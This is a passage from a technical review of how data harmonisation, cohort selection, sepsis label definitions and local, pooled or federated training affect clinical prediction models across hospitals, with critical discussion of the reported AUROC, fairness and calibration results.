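- report patients' characteristics, the number of outcomes and the amount of missing data for each site (10b)
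- discuss harmonisation problems among the study's limitations (16c).

Item 7a is the most important of these for mapping, but it sets no minimum level of detail. Debray and colleagues want authors to report how they standardised measurements and to put long descriptions in a supplement. The item does not specifically mention mapping tables, vocabulary versions or the share of data left unmapped. A paper could say only that each site converted its records to OMOP, which would not let readers reproduce any of the inputs.

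A well-reported choice can still be a poor one, as one of the examples for item 7a shows. A British study predicting hip and knee replacements created a "not recorded" category for missing ethnicity and smoking status, then merged it with the reference category. Readers can see exactly what the researchers did, including that patients of unknown ethnicity became part of the comparison group. The same step would hide a model's failures on Hispanic patients at a site like Song's Site 4.

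## Defining the patient group and the outcome

After a hospital has converted and checked its records, they are still spread over tables of visits, diagnoses, drugs and measurements. Most prediction models need one table with a row for each patient or hospital stay. An analyst must decide which patients or stays belong in that table (the cohort) and which of them had the outcome (the label). Two analysts with identical OMOP tables can make these decisions differently without either being wrong.

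Suppose a study covers people in hospital with COVID-19, and a patient who tested positive on 1 March is admitted with pneumonia on 10 March. The study includes this patient if it accepts positive tests from the ten days before admission, but not if it accepts only the previous seven. Doctors could defend either number. Another patient has no test result, only a diagnosis code. *Who is pregnant?* describes N3C's rule, which accepts a laboratory test, one "strong positive" code, or two "weak positive" codes together, but an analyst may prefer to include only patients with a positive test.

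### Six choices and 64 cohorts

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Cohort Selection Criteria* (August 2026), Haghighathoseini, Wojtusiak and colleagues measured how much cohort selection choices matter. They started with N3C's OMOP data on about 22 million patients and varied six decisions, each with two reasonable options.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Who has COVID-19 | Patients with a positive laboratory test | Patients with diagnosis codes |
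| Which visits are hospital stays | Visit names containing "inpatient", "observ" or "hospital" | N3C's own hospitalisation variable |
| How long before admission a positive result counts | 7 days | 10 days |
| Admission time | Only stays with an exact time | All stays |
| Provider identifier | Only records that have one | All records |
| Location identifier | Only records that have one | All records |

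Six two-way choices give 2⁶, or 64, cohorts. The first four alone give 16, which the team also analysed separately.

The models use data from the first 48 hours in hospital, so the analyst has to decide whether to require an exact admission time. If a record gives only the date, the analyst has to count two calendar days instead. A patient who arrived at 22:00 on 10 March then contributes 26 hours of data, and one who arrived at 01:00 that day contributes 47. Requiring an exact time makes the window the same length for everyone but excludes every patient whose hospital sent only a date.

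The team kept everything else the same. All patients were adults with a first positive diagnosis between August 2020 and December 2021. The inputs were laboratory results, vital signs, medical devices and demographic details, and the outcome was death in hospital. The team filled in missing values with the most common value in the training data. For each cohort, they trained a logistic regression, a random forest (which averages many decision trees) and a gradient boosting model on about 80% of the patients. They tested each model on the held-out patients of every cohort, which gave 4,096 (64 × 64) pairs of training and test cohorts for each kind of model.

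Every model used the same N3C records, so the differences in performance come from the processing choices. The table shows the lowest and highest AUROC across the 64 cohorts.

| Patients | Logistic regression | Random forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.69–0.79 | 0.66–0.78 | 0.59–0.78 |
| Men | 0.68–0.78 | 0.67–0.85 | 0.59–0.90 |
| Women | 0.70–0.80 | 0.69–0.87 | 0.60–0.91 |
| Black | 0.69–0.78 | 0.68–0.86 | 0.61–0.90 |
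| White | 0.68–0.75 | 0.66–0.82 | 0.57–0.86 |
| Asian | 0.71–0.81 | 0.66–0.93 | 0.50–0.97 |
| Hispanic | 0.71–0.81 | 0.70–0.91 | 0.62–0.93 |
| Not Hispanic | 0.68–0.77 | 0.66–0.83 | 0.59–0.88 |

For Asian patients, the gradient boosting model could appear no better than guessing or nearly perfect, depending on which cohorts the team used to train and test it. Logistic regression's performance varied much less in every group.

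### How far to trust the ranges

The first row of the table, which covers all patients across the 64 cohorts, is probably wrong. Its highest value for gradient boosting is 0.78, although the same model reached 0.90 for men and 0.91 for women. In the paper's figures for the first 16 cohorts, the model's maximum is 0.86 for all patients but only 0.75 for men and 0.77 for women. The 64 cohorts include those 16, so their maximum cannot be lower than 0.86. Most likely, the upper ends of the two all-patient ranges were swapped for both the random forest and gradient boosting. If so, the range for all patients across the 64 cohorts is 0.66 to 0.84 for the random forest and 0.59 to 0.86 for gradient boosting. A maximum of 0.86 is still below those for men and women, which is possible because the best pair of cohorts for men may not be the best for women.

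Each range also runs between the two most extreme of 4,096 results, so it is a poor guide to a typical pair. Small groups widen the range further. Suppose a test set has 100 Asian patients, of whom ten died, and the model's true AUROC for Asian patients is 0.75. By a standard formula, the measured AUROC would fall between about 0.57 and 0.93 in 95% of such samples through chance alone. The team did not calculate confidence intervals, because resampling so much data was too slow in N3C's computing environment. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the range from 0.50 to 0.97 comes from the processing choices.

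The paper reports an AUROC of zero for Native Hawaiian and multiracial patients in the cohorts that had none to test. A real AUROC of zero would mean the model ranked every patient who died as lower risk than every patient who survived.

The models' settings may also have exaggerated the effect. The team chose them in advance and did not tune them, which is sensible for a comparison of cohorts. But they report a learning rate of 0.5 for gradient boosting, compared with 0.05 to 0.07 in an earlier paper of theirs. The learning rate controls how strongly each new tree corrects the earlier ones. A high rate makes a model more likely to fit chance patterns in its training data, which may be why gradient boosting varied most. Tuned models might have varied less.

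### The rule about admission times

To see which decisions mattered most, the team trained another decision tree to predict each model's AUROC from the choices behind its training and test cohorts. The admission-time rule was the most important in the 16 cohorts, and it remained important in the 64, alongside the provider-identifier rule. The results section labels the provider rule "decision F", the letter used for the location rule in the methods section, but the abstract also names the provider rule.

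These importance scores show that a rule is associated with AUROC, but not whether it helps or by how much. The team's earlier paper, *Does Cohort Selection Affect Machine Learning from Clinical Data?* (2024), compared four of the cohorts in detail, including a pair that differed in whether stays needed an exact admission time. Requiring an exact time reduced the cohort from 303,418 patients to 124,985, a loss of 59%. The other three decisions together changed the cohort's size by only 7% to 8%.

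The excluded patients differed from those who stayed in death rate and recorded race. The death rate was 15.5% in the larger cohort and 13.05% in the smaller one, which means that about 17% of the excluded patients died. The rule removed 42% of Hispanic patients, 62% of White patients and 96% of patients recorded as having more than one race (3,276 fell to 130). The loss among multiracial patients is too large to be chance. The hospitals that record multiple races are probably ones that send only dates for all their patients. If so, the rule is removing whole sites rather than individual patients with poor timestamps.

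The 2024 paper also tested each model on the patients whom the rule excludes. For gradient boosting, the AUROCs were:

| Training data | Tested on stays with an exact time | Tested on stays without one |
|---|---|---|
| Only stays with an exact time | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| All stays | 0.74 | 0.74 |

A team that used the strict rule for both training and testing would report 0.76, the best figure in the table, and would not see that its model does worse on the other 59% of patients. Training on all stays lowers performance by two points on patients with exact times and raises it by four on the rest.

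The strict rule also reduced performance more for Hispanic patients. Among stays without an exact time, a random forest trained under that rule had an AUROC of 0.59 for Hispanic patients, compared with 0.74 when trained on all stays. For non-Hispanic patients, the AUROCs were 0.65 and 0.70. This is stronger evidence than the wide ranges in the 2026 study because it compares two models on the same patients.

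### Fairness and calibration across the cohorts

Haghighathoseini and colleagues measured demographic parity and equality of opportunity in the 2026 study. Results were similar for men and women but differed between racial, ethnic and age groups, and some racial and age groups had lower values in many of the cohorts.

The differences in demographic parity are weak evidence of unfairness, because older people died of COVID-19 far more often than younger people. Equality of opportunity depends on the number of deaths in each group, which was sometimes very small. The researchers describe the results for small groups as indications rather than proof of bias. Both measures also depend on the predicted-risk cut-off for flagging a patient, which the main text does not give.

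N3C's sites record race under many labels, which the team recoded into six groups: Black, White, Asian, Native Hawaiian, multiple race and unknown. They merged Chinese, Filipino, Korean and other specific labels into Asian, and put "no matching concept" under unknown. OMOP's convention labels multiracial patients "no matching concept", so they count as unknown at sites that follow it and as multiple race at sites that don't. None of the six groups is for American Indian or Alaska Native patients. The team used one recoding throughout, so the study does not show how a different one would have changed its fairness results.

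Calibration also varied with the choice of training and test cohorts, even between models with similar AUROCs. Class weighting explains part of the miscalibration. In the 2024 paper, logistic regression and the random forest greatly overestimated the risk of death, while gradient boosting came closest to the true rates. The first two were trained with balanced class weights, which give the few patients who died the same total weight as the many who survived. With a death rate of 13%, each death counts about 6.7 times as much as a survival, which multiplies the predicted odds by roughly the same factor. A patient with a true risk of 10% (odds of 0.11) would then get predicted odds of 0.74, or a risk of about 43%. The weighting hardly changes how patients rank by risk, so AUROC does not reveal the problem. A model trained with class weights needs to be recalibrated before a doctor sees its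 predicted risks.

The 2024 paper also found that calibration got worse when a model was tested on patients outside its training cohort, most clearly when it was trained on the strictest cohort and tested on the most inclusive one. This is partly because mortality was 12.9% to 13.1% in the cohorts with exact times and 15.2% to 15.5% in the others.

### One written definition at several sites

Researchers who agree on one definition can still end up with different cohorts, because someone has to turn the definition into a query. The US eMERGE network links DNA samples to health records and needs to find patients with the same disease at every site. One site writes a phenotype definition, with code lists and a flowchart, and programmers at the other sites implement it on their own databases.

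Programmers at different sites can interpret the same written definition differently. If a definition of type 2 diabetes requires two diagnoses and an abnormal blood sugar, they must decide whether a problem list entry counts as a diagnosis or only visit diagnoses do, whether two codes from the same day are enough, and whether "abnormal" means the laboratory's own flag or a threshold they choose. Sites that decide differently can end up with slightly different patient groups, even though all of them have followed the definition.

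Real differences between patients add to this. *eMERGEing progress in genomics* reports that in the network's study of type 2 diabetes, both the proportion of cases and the estimated effect of a gene variant varied considerably between sites. The combined estimate matched those from larger, purpose-built collections. This is reassuring for genetics, where only the combined estimate matters, but less so for a prediction model, because a hospital that uses the model gets the errors of its own label and not the network's average.

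eMERGE then tested whether a common data model would help. In the study that *Facilitating phenotype transfer using a common data model* (2019) describes, the sites converted their records to OMOP, and the researchers rewrote two existing definitions as OMOP queries that every site could run. Running a query took a site less than a day, where implementing a definition by hand had taken weeks. Some sites could compare the new group of patients with the one from their original implementation, and agreement ranged from 43% to 100%.

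The disagreements came from faults in the original queries, faults in the OMOP version, changes in the data since the first run, and problems in the databases. Running one query at every site also showed that the original implementations had differed, although all the sites had started from the same code lists and flowcharts.

A shared query therefore removes differences in how programmers interpret a definition, but not differences in the underlying data, such as those caused by unmapped tests. Laboratory results were the hardest part of the conversion because sites had coded them locally. An error in a shared query also affects every site at once. The 64 cohorts, which all came from data already in OMOP, show that a shared query doesn't settle which definition to use.

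### When does sepsis begin?

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. It is one of the most common targets for hospital prediction models and one of the hardest outcomes to define, because no single test or field in the record identifies it. Researchers usually use the 2016 Sepsis-3 definition, which requires signs that doctors suspected an infection and a rise of at least two points in the SOFA score, a measure of how badly the organs are working.

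Sepsis-3 gives no exact time of onset, but a model that predicts sepsis hours ahead needs one. *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* (Cohen, Foster and colleagues, 2024) tested the three interpretations in use, which place onset when the SOFA score has risen by two points, when doctors first suspect an infection, or at whichever comes first.

One study used MIMIC-III, the intensive-care records of a single Boston hospital. It defined suspected infection as an antibiotic followed by a blood culture within 24 hours, or a blood culture followed by an antibiotic within 72 hours. The time of suspicion was the earlier of the two events. The SOFA score had to rise between 24 hours before that time and 12 hours after it.

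They also excluded patients who developed sepsis within four hours of entering intensive care, because a model would have almost no data on them. Two imaginary patients illustrate an unexpected effect of this sensible step. Times are in hours since entering intensive care.

| | Organ failure | Suspected infection | Onset at organ failure | Onset at suspicion | Onset at the earlier time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
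| Patient 1 | 3 | 10 | 3, excluded | 10 | 3, excluded |
| Patient 2 | 12 | 2 | 12 | 2, excluded | 2, excluded |

The interpretation of the sepsis definition changes which patients are in the study and the time assigned to their sepsis. The study had between 867 and 2,178 admissions with sepsis, depending on the interpretation and the SOFA window.

The team trained three models to predict sepsis up to six hours ahead: boosted trees, a neural network that processes measurements in sequence, and a survival model, which estimates the time until an event. The first AUROC in each cell is from the main analysis. The second is from models retrained after excluding the same patients under every interpretation.

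| Onset of sepsis | Boosted trees | Neural network | Survival model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected infection | 0.869, then 0.851 | 0.856, then 0.805 | 0.844, then 0.795 |
| Organ failure | 0.832, then 0.832 | 0.805, then 0.796 | 0.799, then 0.785 |
| The earlier of the two | 0.829 | 0.793 | 0.780 |

In the main analysis, the survival model was the worst of the three under every interpretation. Yet it scored 0.844 for onset at suspected infection, higher than the 0.829 that the best model, boosted trees, scored for onset at the earlier time. Readers who saw these two results in separate papers could have concluded that the survival model was better.

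In the second analysis, which used the same patients throughout, the gap between the best and worst interpretations shrank from 6.4 points to 1.5 for the survival model, from 6.3 to 1.2 for the neural network and from 4.0 to 2.2 for boosted trees. The misleading reversal also disappeared, because the survival model's best score was now 0.795. Most of the effect therefore came from the choice of patients and less from the onset time itself. Cohen and colleagues make this point too, although their title emphasises the definition.

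Widening or narrowing the window for the SOFA rise changed the number of patients a good deal but hardly affected the models. Accepting other samples besides blood cultures as a sign of suspected infection lowered the AUROC of every model under every interpretation. For boosted trees with onset at suspicion, the AUROC fell from 0.869 to 0.847.

### A label made from doctors' actions

Suspected infection is not necessarily the best definition of onset, even though it gives the highest AUROC, because its time comes from orders for cultures and antibiotics. A model that predicts it well is therefore partly predicting when doctors will act. *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* (2023) shows how strongly such orders can determine a Sepsis-3 label. A model given only whether doctors suspected an infection reproduced the label with a fit of 98%. In those data,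 the requirement for organ failure added almost nothing.

The sepsis label depends on how each site's antibiotic and culture codes are mapped. If a site's antibiotic codes do not map, none of its patients will be labelled as having suspected infection or sepsis, and a model trained on its data would learn from septic patients labelled as healthy. If the codes for only one antibiotic are missing, the site loses just the patients who received that drug and no other, and its overall sepsis rate would still look plausible. Counting cultures and antibiotic courses separately at each site would show the gap.

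### One set of predictions, three definitions

To isolate the effect of the label, researchers can compare the same predictions with several definitions. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) did this at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. They used the second version of a sepsis model from the EHR software maker Epic, which they had trained on their own patients with Sepsis-3 as the label. For more than five months in 2024, the model scored every adult patient every 15 minutes, but doctors did not see the scores. They then compared the scores for 198,494 hospital visits with three sepsis definitions.

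| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Research | Reporting on hospital quality | Public health surveillance |
| Visits with sepsis | 5,832 (2.9%) | 2,366 (1.2%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| AUPRC | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Calibration error | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| AUROC for patients admitted after planned surgery | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The same scores look excellent or only good depending on how sepsis is defined, and the ranking of the definitions depends on the measure. SEP-1 gives the best AUROC, but Sepsis-3 gives the best AUPRC, and the paper concludes that the model performed best on Sepsis-3. However, a model that guessed at random would have an AUPRC about equal to the share of visits with sepsis, which differs between the definitions. The model's AUPRC is about 13 times that baseline for SEP-1, 8 times for Sepsis-3 and 6 times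 for the Adult Sepsis Event, so SEP-1 also ranks first when AUPRC is compared with the baseline.

The sepsis definition matters most for patients admitted after planned surgery. A hospital would find that the model works very well for them under SEP-1 but is little better than guessing under the Adult Sepsis Event definition. The SEP-1 result is less certain because SEP-1 gave only 55 cases in this group, while the other two definitions gave about 200 each.

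Comparisons between racial groups varied less across definitions. The AUROC was three to five points higher for Black patients than for White patients under all three, so an audit by race based on AUROC would have led to the same conclusion with any of them.

Doctors' decisions can also affect the data available to a model. When Dutta and colleagues kept only the predictions made before a doctor first ordered a lactate test, a common step when sepsis is suspected, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Some of the model's apparent skill came from predictions made after doctors had become concerned. The AUPRC rose to 0.38 in the same analysis, but removing predictions also changes which patients remain.

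### Comparing published sepsis models

Most studies use a single definition, but not the same one, so comparing their results means comparing different targets. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found that models tended to have higher AUROCs when the label came from ICD codes than when it came from Sepsis-3. Its explanation is that diagnosis codes usually reflect cases that doctors have confirmed, while Sepsis-3 is meant to identify the illness earlier, which is harder. A lower AUROC may therefore reflect a harder target rather than a worse model.

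*Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning*, a 2021 systematic review, points out that a broader definition of sepsis gives a model more cases to learn from. But it also adds milder cases, which are harder to tell apart from other intensive care patients.

The definition also affects which patients a subgroup audit counts as having sepsis. *Disparities in Social Determinants among Performances of Mortality Prediction with Machine Learning* (2021) applied several sepsis criteria and found that the share of patients with sepsis differed significantly by race, insurance, marital status and language. Among the 5,783 patients who met Sepsis-3, mortality prediction models performed significantly worse for Spanish speakers. Sepsis-3 was the strictest criterion in that study, but at Mass General Brigham it yielded more cases than either alternative. How inclusive a definition is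 depends on the rules it is compared with and on how each team implements them.

Using one definition everywhere makes sites comparable, but that definition can still mislabel patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* applied Sepsis-3 at several American health systems and lists as a limitation that Sepsis-3 agreed imperfectly with doctors' reviews of the records. If the agreement is worse at one site, the model will seem to perform worse there even if its predictions are just as good.

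A study that uses Sepsis-3 can limit these problems by publishing the query that creates the label, including the rules for cultures, antibiotics and onset. It should also apply the same patient exclusions to every definition it compares. For a model that a hospital plans to use, the most useful definition is closest to the decision that the alert should support. If the aim is earlier antibiotics, for instance, the label could begin when a doctor orders antibiotics, because the alert has to come before that order.

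## Training one model on data from several sites

Once each hospital has a cohort and a label, researchers have to decide where to train the model and how to make the hospitals' inputs match. These decisions are separate, since a team can pool records whose codes still differ, or map every hospital's codes to one vocabulary without moving the records.

### Local, pooled or federated training

A hospital that trains a model on its own records needs no agreement with anyone else, and the model is fitted to its own patients, tests and coding habits, but the hospital has a shortage of cases. If an outcome occurs in 1% of 2,000 intensive-care stays, the model has only 20 cases to learn from.

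Pooling data from several hospitals gives a model more cases to learn from. Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018), in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, trained one model on data from many of the hospitals in eICU, an American database. The model worked well at hospitals outside its training data, even compared with a model retrained on the hospital's own records. But eICU already holds its hospitals' data in one format, so the test left out most of the conversion problems that separate hospitals face. Pooling also needs a central store that every hospital accepts, and the model can learn a large hospital's habits at the expense of a small one's.

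Federated training needs no central data store, but nobody can inspect all the hospitals' data when something goes wrong. A hospital can also take a model trained elsewhere and continue training it on local records, so only the model has to be shared.

### Three ways to match the inputs

| Method | What the team does | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-mapped variables | Experts map local codes to a fixed list | Someone has checked each input's meaning and unit | The model loses everything that is not on the list |
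| Learned code alignment | A program matches codes that have similar descriptions or occur in similar records | It can cover rare codes at little cost | It can match codes that differ in meaning |
| Text descriptions | A text model reads the name of each code | New codes need no mapping | It depends on readable names, and numbers need separate treatment |

Teams can combine these methods, as Sun and colleagues did when they aligned Taiwanese and American codes, first with official tables and then with a language model. *Bridging the EHR Divide* (2026), a related study of Taiwanese insurance records, found that pretrained models kept much of their predictive value on American data, and kept more of it when predicting new diseases than when predicting readmission or admission to intensive care.

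Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026) write in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* that automatic alignment can perform much worse than expert mapping. They used expert mapping in their own study of three health systems, described below.

### What federated averaging assumes

Federated averaging, the cycle of local training and weighted averaging described in the first section, combines model weights by position. If position 517 holds the weight for creatinine at one hospital and for an antibiotic at another, the average is meaningless. All sites must therefore agree on the list of inputs, their order, their units and any cut-offs before training starts.

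More rounds of training can repair some breaches of this agreement. Suppose a drug deserves a weight of 0.8. Hospital A has 3,000 patients and has mapped the drug, while Hospital B has 1,000 patients and has not. At B the input is always zero, so training there never changes the weight. If A's training reaches 0.8 in every round, the weights are:

| Round | Hospital A returns | Hospital B returns | Average |
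|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The shared weight approaches the right value, but B's patients still look untreated when the hospital uses the model. A unit error has a lasting effect on the weight. In the first section's creatinine example, where one hospital left its values in µmol/L, each site would pull the weight towards its own value in every round, so the average would stay wrong for both.

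### Harmonised intensive-care benchmarks

Much of the research on multi-site models uses public intensive-care databases, because researchers can obtain them and compare methods on the same patients. The databases have different structures and identifiers, so researchers must harmonise them first. A common tool for this is ricu, a free package that defines clinical variables as shared concepts across databases.

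Yet Another ICU Benchmark (YAIB) builds on ricu. *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025) describes YAIB as having two parts, one that harmonises the databases, selects the patients and creates the labels, and another that trains and tests the models. Two teams that use YAIB can therefore compare their models without first having to agree on how to define sepsis.

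These collections have grown quickly. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023) used four databases from the Netherlands, Switzerland and the United States, and concluded that adding hospitals increases the chance that at least one resembles the next hospital to use the model. *Towards Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2024) added two Chinese databases. Patients in one of its sources have an average age of under one year, compared with over 60 in others. Normal creatinine levels differ greatly between those groups, so a model trained on both needs each patient's age as an input.

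Tests can also be unreliable when datasets contain the same patient stays. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) harmonised nine datasets, including MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, which come from the same Boston hospital. It kept only the MIMIC-III data from before the hospital changed its software, so that no patient stay appeared in both.

Later models often reuse the same variables, as *PULSE-ICU* (2025) did with YAIB's list to align three databases. But YAIB has only 48 variables that change over time, while the databases hold thousands of distinct codes. Also, if every model in a benchmark receives the same harmonised variables, the benchmark cannot show whether harmonising them helped.

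### A Stanford model at other hospitals

A foundation model reads whole records instead of a short list, but it still needs familiar codes. Guo, Fries and colleagues (2024), in *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model*, tested the Stanford model CLMBR at SickKids, a children's hospital in Toronto, and on MIMIC-IV. Both sites had converted their records to OMOP. For eight outcomes, including death and low sodium, the team compared it with gradient boosting trained on each site's own data. The mean AUROCs were:

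| Model | SickKids | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting, trained locally | 0.855 | 0.807 |
| Stanford model with a locally trained classifier | 0.880 | 0.828 |
| The same, after further training on local records | 0.901 | 0.848 |

The gain in the second row could be due to chance, but the gain after further training was statistically significant at both sites. Average calibration error also fell, from about 0.015 to between 0.005 and 0.006. After further training, the Stanford model needed only 128 labelled patients per outcome to match gradient boosting trained on all the labelled patients.

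However, OMOP did not make the codes fully compatible. The Stanford model processed 51% fewer events at SickKids than a model trained there from scratch, and 31% fewer in MIMIC, because its vocabulary lacked many of the codes.

The gap was larger when the same group moved a model from SickKids to MIMIC. *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 69.8% of MIMIC's events had no match in the SickKids vocabulary. The transferred model reached an AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.842 for one trained on MIMIC. That difference also reflects the move from children to adults in intensive care, so it doesn't isolate the effect of vocabulary. The paper still recommends prioritising vocabulary alignment.

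In *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model*, Nicora, Negri and colleagues (2026) used OMOP's hierarchy to match an Italian hospital's codes to the Stanford model's vocabulary. When a code was missing from the vocabulary, they looked for an equivalent or broader concept up to three levels away. This matched 98% of diagnosis codes, 75% of procedures, 69% of laboratory tests and 36% of drugs.

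They then predicted patients' length of stay. Across the whole hospital, the best model using the Stanford embeddings explained about 70% of the variation on a logarithmic scale. Much of that may come from telling departments apart, since the median stay was two days in surgery and 22 in rehabilitation. Within rehabilitation, the embeddings explained 33% and simple counts of codes explained 36%. In oncology, the figures were 16% and 17%. The counts also used the matched codes, so the comparison does not measure how much the unmatched drugs mattered.

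### Three health systems and 122,251 intensive-care stays

In an August 2026 study, Burkhart and colleagues examined separately how well a model transfers between hospitals and how much it gains from other hospitals' data. They used 22,000 stays from the University of Chicago, 65,756 from Northwestern Medicine, also in the Chicago area, and 34,495 from MIMIC-IV. Experts had mapped all three datasets to the Common Longitudinal ICU Data Format (CLIF), a common data model for intensive care.

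#### From records to tokens

The model reads each stay as a sequence of tokens, which are entries from a fixed vocabulary. The example below is imaginary.

| Time | What happened | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | A woman arrives | Age group, sex, race, ethnicity, admission type |
| 08:20 | A doctor orders a creatinine test | "Creatinine ordered" |
| 09:10 | The result is 1.4 mg/dL | "Creatinine, eighth tenth" |
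| 10:00 | She moves to intensive care | "Left emergency department", "entered intensive care" |

The team turned numbers into tokens by sorting the values of each test, vital sign and drug dose into deciles. They learned the cut-offs and the 1,344-token vocabulary from MIMIC's training patients, then applied both unchanged to the Chicago hospitals' data.

Combining a test and its value in one token is sensible. In tokenization experiments at SickKids, Guo and colleagues found that combined tokens outperformed separate ones on 73 of 74 prediction tasks, though only by 0.008 AUROC on average.

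Using Boston's decile cut-offs at all three sites gives each token the same meaning, so a creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL always falls into the same group. If each hospital had calculated its own deciles, the highest tenth could have started at 4 mg/dL at one and 2 mg/dL at another. However, the groups fit Boston's patients best, and a drug that none of Boston's training patients received has no token of its own. A unit error would be hard to spot in the tokens, since a site reporting creatinine in µmol/L would seem to have thousands of patients in the highest tenth.

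#### Training and transfer

The generative model learns to predict the next token in each sequence. The team trained a standard version with one pass through the data and an extended version with five. For each stay, they gave the model the first 24 hours of data and took its internal summary, a list of 1,024 numbers. A logistic regression used this summary to predict 12 later events, such as death, ventilation or very low potassium. They compared these predictions with those from logistic regression and LightGBM, a gradient-boosting program, both using the tokens directly.

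| Model | Tested at the same site | Tested at another site | Loss | Trained on all three sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.764 | 0.687 | 0.077 | 0.776 |
| LightGBM | 0.793 | 0.715 | 0.079 | 0.795 |
| Generative model, one pass | 0.787 | 0.768 | 0.019 | 0.800 |
| Generative model, five passes | 0.810 | 0.785 | 0.025 | 0.816 |

The extended generative model's mean AUROC over the three sites and 12 outcomes fell by 0.025 when it was applied to another site, about a third of LightGBM's drop. For predicting death, LightGBM did better at Northwestern, with an AUROC of 0.949 against the generative model's 0.907. When the Northwestern models were applied to MIMIC, LightGBM fell to 0.808 and the generative model to 0.872.

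Part of the difference may come from how the models were tested. The paper describes fitting the final logistic regressions on each dataset's own training patients. If the team also did this for transferred models, the generative model benefited from the new hospital's labelled patients, while LightGBM was transferred unchanged. The generative model's small drop in performance would then apply to hospitals with labelled cases, and a hospital without any could see a larger drop.

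The averages also give rare outcomes as much weight as common ones. Sodium below 120 occurred after the first day in only 0.2% of patients. At that rate, the University of Chicago's test set of about 4,400 stays would contain about nine cases, too few for a reliable AUROC. The study's two measures, AUROC and AUPRC, both assess how well a model ranks patients, not whether its predicted risks stayed accurate at a new hospital.

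#### What the other hospitals' data added

Pooling all three sites raised the extended model's AUROC from 0.810 to 0.816. LightGBM gained only 0.002 on average, and at two of the three sites its pooled version was slightly worse than the local one.

With ten rounds of federated training, the one-pass model scored 0.011 to 0.024 below the pooled model, depending on the site. It matched the local model at the University of Chicago and scored slightly below the local models at the other two sites. A variant with momentum, which carries over part of the previous update, did about as well. A more elaborate method that adapts the size of each update did far worse, scoring 0.13 to 0.17 below the pooled model.

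Mean AUROC levelled off after five to ten rounds of averaging the sites' model weights. It was 0.767 when the weights were averaged once, after each site had finished training, 0.779 with five rounds, and 0.781 with both ten and 50. This is encouraging for hospitals with little computing support, since all of them must exchange weights in every round.

Data from the other hospitals helped most when local data were scarce. The team trained local models on increasing numbers of stays and compared them with a federated model trained on data from the other two sites. The local models caught up after roughly 3,000 training examples, though the number varied by hospital and measure. A new or small unit could therefore start with a shared model and rely more on its own data as they accumulate.

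All the models used data that experts had mapped to CLIF. No version was trained on the original codes for comparison, so the study cannot measure how much the mapping contributed to any of these results. Burkhart and colleagues call a common data model an "enabling layer" that makes multi-site training possible but does not guarantee better predictions.

#### An earlier study that favoured simpler models

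In an earlier comparison on OMOP data, however, logistic regression and XGBoost transferred better than two kinds of neural network when predicting dementia, lung cancer and bipolar disorder. John, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of deep learning and conventional methods for disease onset prediction*, trained the models on six databases and tested them on eleven from North America, Europe and Asia.

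The two studies are compatible because they trained their neural networks differently. John and colleagues trained theirs only to predict the outcome, from a flat list of the past year's diagnoses and drugs. Some of their training sets had very few cases, including one with 21 cases of lung cancer. On the two largest databases, the neural networks did as well as the simpler models. Burkhart and colleagues' model first learned from every event in the sequence, which gave it much more to learn from than the outcomes alone. John and colleagues suggested that pretraining might help.

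### Learning from text in three languages

A model that takes test names as text may not need mapped codes. Hur, Kwak and colleagues tried this in *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model* (April 2026), using about 298,000 stays from seven public datasets. Four of the datasets are American, and the others come from the Netherlands, Switzerland and Austria.

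One program turns each row of a hospital's tables into a line of text with the event type and each field's name and value. It drops columns that hold only identifiers and encodes numbers digit by digit. For Dutch and German records, a language model translates individual words into English and leaves abbreviations unchanged. A neural network then turns each line into an embedding, and another reads the resulting sequence to make predictions.

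The models used data from the first 12 hours in intensive care to predict death, long stays, kidney injury and seven laboratory results, with the prediction period starting 12 hours later. For comparison, the team trained a model on YAIB's 48 variables, which they mapped by hand for the three datasets YAIB did not already cover. The table shows mean AUROCs for this model and the better of two text-based designs.

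| Inputs | Trained on one dataset | Trained on all seven, as reported | Trained on all seven, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hand-mapped variables | 0.780 | 0.774 | 0.769 |
| Text without translation | 0.776 | 0.784 | 0.781 |
| Text with translation | 0.776 | 0.788 | 0.784 |

The last column is needed because the paper's averages for joint training are about 0.004 higher than the mean of the seven results it lists. Its averages for single datasets are correct.

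Pooling helped the text models and hurt the hand-mapped one on both the reported and recalculated averages. This may be because 48 shared variables leave little more to learn from other hospitals. But the best text model beat the best hand-mapped one by only 0.008 on the reported average and 0.004 on the recalculated one, and its average varied by about 0.006 between training runs. The improvement was 0.013 on one Chicago-area dataset and zero on the Swiss one. When the team adapted models to a new dataset using 10% of its training data, the two approaches performed about equally.

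The experiment also does not isolate the effect of mapping, because the text models read every recorded event while the hand-mapped model had only its 48 variables. The better text model could search the patient's earlier history as well. Hur and colleagues did not measure translation errors, which could matter most for rare clinical terms.

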